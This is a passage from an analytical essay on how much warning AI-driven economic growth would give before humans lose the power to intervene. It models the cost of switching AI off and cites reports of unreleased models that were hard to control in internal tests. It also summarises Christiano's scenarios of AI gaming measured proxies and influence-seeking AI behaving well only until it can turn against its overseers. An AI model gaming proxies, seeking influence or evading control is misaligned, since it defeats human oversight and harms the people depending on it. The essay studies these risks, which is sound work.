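Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a system that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's best released model. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data. The company had no plans to release Model 2, which it called one of many exploratory versions trained in its normal research. It also reported signs that AI was improving faster at automated research. Anthropic was less confident than before in its risk assessment because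 the most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

Model 2 supports Kokotajlo's premise that developers can use an AI for important work before the wider economy has it. It isn't evidence of a large gap, because Anthropic described its improvement over Mythos 5 as smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

Some delays have been short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 1 the company was saying it would soon release Astra broadly, but would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. A delay of some weeks barely changes when a takeoff would show up in growth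 figures.

Developers also hold models back for commercial reasons. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* includes a skeptical response to the alarm over an earlier version of Mythos, noting that Anthropic said the model was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make it more efficient first. This still fits Kokotajlo's argument, because he expects powerful AI to be too expensive for ordinary work at first, and a developer can find it worth using long before most customers would.

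Mills's November 2026 report suggests a wider gap. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her that the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely, and the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Outsiders can't easily check the sources' fears, and "far more powerful" doesn't specify the size of the gap. But some of the abilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

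The report is good evidence that control is already a practical problem, but not that the point of no return has passed. Mills writes that the internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field, and some insiders believe the control problems are fixable. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. People who can still make those choices have not lost control, though employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit first.

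Keeping the best models inside companies would also make Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario more likely, even without a cold war. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls deciding who gets access to frontier AI a new form of power. The economy could still benefit, since Mills notes that companies could sell products for science or business that use a model without giving customers the model itself. Companies also have a strong reason to sell something, because investors have trillions of dollars that depend on AI revenue.

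Useful notice depends on how far internal systems are ahead of the AI in use in the economy. In the tripling model, if people lost control when the best internal system could match all human output, a six-month lead would reduce useful notice from 1.75 years to 1.25 years. A two-year lead would reduce it to minus three months.

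## What happens to the power to intervene while output is doubling

Suppose Christiano is right that growth will accelerate before anyone loses control of AI, and everyone can see from official figures that world output is on course to double within four years. People's power to intervene might still shrink each year, because AI becomes harder to give up as it produces more of what they live on.

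### The cost of switching AI off

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* models AI output as tripling every year, which gives a rough measure of how much output the world would lose if governments intervened by switching off every AI system. If human output stays at 100, world output falls by AI's share of the total, which is a/(1 + a), where a is AI output divided by human output.

| When governments switch AI off | Fall in output if human work continues undisturbed | Fall if each lost dollar of AI output also disrupts 50 cents of human output |
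|---|---|---|
| Four years before AI output equals human output | 1% | 2% |
| Three years before | 4% | 5% |
| Two years before | 10% | 15% |
| One year before | 25% | 38% |
| When they are equal | 50% | 75% |

If human work continues undisturbed, output only falls back to 100, so on average people end up no poorer than before AI. But by then they have taken on mortgages and governments have promised pensions based on higher incomes. The last column is probably more realistic, since a hospital that has used AI to schedule operations for three years can't go back to its old system in an afternoon. The 50-cent figure is invented, but with that much disruption, switching AI off when AI and human output are equal would leave the world half as rich as before AI.

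In this model, the first unmistakable growth figure comes out about 1.75 years before the outputs are equal. Switching AI off at that point would already reduce world output by about 13%. If a legislature then took two years to pass a law, the reduction would grow to 57%.

When AI and human work complement each other, people get earlier warning, but switching AI off reduces output more. Under the earlier formula, where output is 100 × (1 + √a)², published figures first show growth above 10% about 4.75 years before the one-year doubling, if human output would otherwise grow by 3% a year. That is three years sooner than in the simple model. But when AI does a ninth as much work as people, switching it off cuts output by 44%, compared with 10% in the simple model.

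Governments could also stop AI from advancing without switching it off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) describes an international agreement that would ban the largest training runs and gather AI chips in monitored data centers, while people kept using existing systems. If this held AI output at its current level, nobody would lose existing income, and the world would give up only future growth. In the tripling model, that growth is 20% over the following year if governments act two years before the outputs are equal, and 50% if they act one year before.

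Restricting only training is easier, but it works only while existing systems are safe to use. Once developers have trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, or help build one that could, governments also have to control who runs it. That is harder because, as Barnett notes, a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments that wait could therefore be left with only the harder option.

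### How people come to depend on AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI that runs essential infrastructure to a power grid, which a country can physically shut off, but only by causing immense harm. It also argues that taking AI out of the armed forces would endanger a country's security. A government would therefore want its rivals to remove AI from their forces at the same time, and would need a way to check that they had.

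On his AI safety podcast, Filan (2021) asked Christiano why people couldn't take back the work they had given to AI. Christiano answered that they might have no comparably efficient alternative. They might also be unsure whether things were going badly until AI systems could stop them from taking the work back. He compared humanity's likely position to that of a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. His best guess was that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labor obsolete in one to five years.

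The sources of public revenue could change nearly as quickly. If governments taxed AI and human output at the same rate in the tripling model, AI's share of tax revenue would rise from 10% to 50% in two years. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments that depend on AI for revenue would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as in states that depend on oil.

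The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. *Position* wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. But Norway already had strong institutions, so its example supports settling taxes and political rights before the revenue from AI arrives.

People may also forget how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite a study of experienced doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. When they worked without it again, their detection rate was 21% lower than before. Park and colleagues model the loss of skill as

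dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where H is human skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. The first part of the equation is learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second is forgetting. α and β set the speed of each, and the small constant ε allows people who have lost nearly everything to relearn, but very slowly.

If people delegate everything, skill shrinks at the rate β. Four years of full delegation would destroy about 9% of skill with the value Park and colleagues fitted to airline pilots, and 98% with the value for the bowel doctors. Each value comes from a single measurement, so we can't use the model to predict how well a society would cope without AI after four years. Park and colleagues also found in simulations that people who did 20% of tasks without AI kept nearly twice as much skill. Hospitals and armies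 could require such practice, which would reduce output a little now but make stopping easier later.

Finally, growth gives more people a reason to oppose restraint. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against it as they become richer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a possible bloc of "AI-loyalists" that would also include workers and suppliers whose livelihoods depend on AI's expansion. Barnett considers the companies' influence reversible but society's dependence on AI hard to reverse. This seems right, since a government can restrict lobbying by law but can't quickly replace a quarter of the economy.

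### Losing control during a boom

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how this could end. Trial and error makes AI good at goals that are easy to measure, but these are only rough substitutes for what people want. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints, and an AI trained to lower the number of reports may learn to suppress them.

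At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy becomes more complex, they come to need AI to do this, and that AI has had the same kind of training. Meanwhile, they really are getting richer, so well-informed people can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that something is. Countries that slow down will quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

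The essay also describes a more violent ending. Some AI systems may seek influence for themselves and behave well only because being useful is the best way to get it. Once society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, the influence-seeking ones lose that reason to behave. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures. In this scenario, dependence makes AI more dangerous as well as harder to stop.

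A 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues argues that people could lose their influence without any AI planning a takeover. As Jedlička summarizes it, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and institutions slowly stop serving human interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants distort the values behind the teams' work, important work could drift away from what people want before AI does any of it alone. The process might be gradual and still take only a few years, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

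Jedlička mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would slow it down. He expects organized resistance, and cites the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811–12 and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. But the textile workers failed to stop the looms. The screenwriters did win limits on the use of AI, but at a time when studios still needed people to write scripts. Strikes are a weaker threat once employers can manage without the strikers, so this kind of resistance probably works best early in a takeoff.

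In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic thought it more likely that a few people would gain most of the power than that everyone would lose it. The critic argued that shareholders would still expect the profits, and that politicians could win votes by opposing AI projects that left people starving. Another critic doubted that gradual disempowerment could happen at all if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intended. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied, in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even perfectly loyal AI might not solve problems that require cooperation. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or they might only find more sophisticated ways to threaten each other. The co-author was unsure which, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

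If power ends up with a few people, only they will still be able to stop AI, and they profit most from letting it continue.

### How growth could help people respond

Growth makes some responses easier. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson argues that a slower takeoff gives researchers more time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet cause a catastrophe. It also gives AI more time to spread around the world, which makes it less likely that one company or country gains a decisive advantage.

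If governments spent a fixed share of output on inspectors and safety research, that budget would double when output doubled. AI could do some of the research, so work that would once have taken decades might take four years. But AI also speeds up the work that makes it more powerful. In the tripling model, AI output grows 81-fold in four years, so a safety budget that only doubled would fall far behind.

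Failures of weaker systems can teach developers what to fix and show the public what could go wrong. But Christiano notes that developers who are very good at catching small failures may prevent the medium-sized ones that would have persuaded governments to act. The public could then mistake good repairs for evidence that AI is safe.

### Does visible danger lead to action?

Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond well even if AI were visibly transforming the world. In 2021 he compared such a situation to Covid. Everyone could see the pandemic, but regulators kept working at their usual slow pace, and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed.

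Covid also gives some support to the opposite view. Governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks in March 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines before the end of the year. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and Britain's by about 10%, partly because people chose to stay at home. Governments can evidently take blunt and very expensive action quickly, but they did worse at measures that required foresight. They would probably find it easier to cut the power to data centers than to decide which AI research is safe enough to allow, which would require a lot of foresight.

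The response to ozone depletion is a better example of success. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals responsible, and by 1996 rich countries had almost entirely stopped producing the most important ones. The ozone layer is now recovering.

But the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer were a tiny part of the economy, and companies could make substitutes. AI is at a comparable stage when it produces about 1% of world output, before growth looks unusual. Rich countries also took 11 years to end production of the chemicals after scientists discovered the ozone hole, whereas in the tripling model AI goes from 1% of human output to 100% in a little over four years.

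Barnett's example is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. This suggests that rivals can agree to limits and let each other check compliance when the danger is great enough. However, the two countries signed the first of these treaties in 1991, 46 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and neither country's living standards depended on its warheads.

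Fast growth may not look like a danger. Unlike a pandemic, growth of 10% a year looks like good news to anyone whose income is rising. People who lose their jobs will see it differently, and Jedlička points out that their reaction depends more on whom they blame than on whether AI was the cause. Everyone could therefore conclude from growth figures that AI matters and still not want to restrain it.

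### What is possible and what people would accept

Governments could probably still cut the power to large data centers late in a four-year doubling, if AI hadn't become able to stop them. Whether voters, companies and generals would accept this is a separate question. Suppose they would accept a fall in output of up to L, written as a fraction. In the tripling model, with human work undisturbed, switching AI off stays acceptable until

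ln((1 − L)/L) / ln 3

years before AI output equals human output. The last column of the table treats that date as the point of no return.

| Largest fall in output that people would accept | Last acceptable time to switch AI off | Useful notice from the first unmistakable growth figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, like world output in 2020 | 3.2 years before the outputs are equal | −1.4 years |
| 10%, like Britain's in 2020 | 2 years before | −0.25 years |
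| 25% | 1 year before | 0.75 years |
| 40%, about the share of US output that went to the Second World War at its peak | 0.4 years before | 1.4 years |

The comparisons are loose because people expected the losses of 2020 to be temporary, and wartime spending created jobs instead of destroying them. Still, a society willing to give up 40% of its output would have less than three years longer to act than one willing to give up only 3%.

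The loss people would accept can also change. Suppose they would tolerate a 3% loss at first, but would tolerate 25% after a serious AI accident 18 months before the outputs are equal. Switching AI off would have been politically impossible for about 20 months before the accident, and would then be possible for six months. The response window can therefore reopen if it is still physically possible to stop AI.

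Those means can weaken as well. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years at the low end of that range, and less than one after three years at the high end. A finished model is also easy to hide. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Cutting the power to large data centers might still be possible but no longer enough.

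Barnett sees no clear points of no return here, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and developers don't know what a new system will be able to do until they train it. He recommends that governments act early, since they may recognize a threshold only after crossing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so heavy dependence on AI alone isn't enough.

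Different ways of intervening could therefore fail at different times. If AI output equals human output at the start of 2040, a ban on new training might stop being sufficient in 2037, removing AI from the armed forces might become too dangerous in 2038, and switching off civilian systems might become too expensive in 2039. If the first unmistakable growth figure were published in the spring of 2038, it would come after a training ban had stopped being sufficient and give about a year of useful notice for switching off civilian systems.
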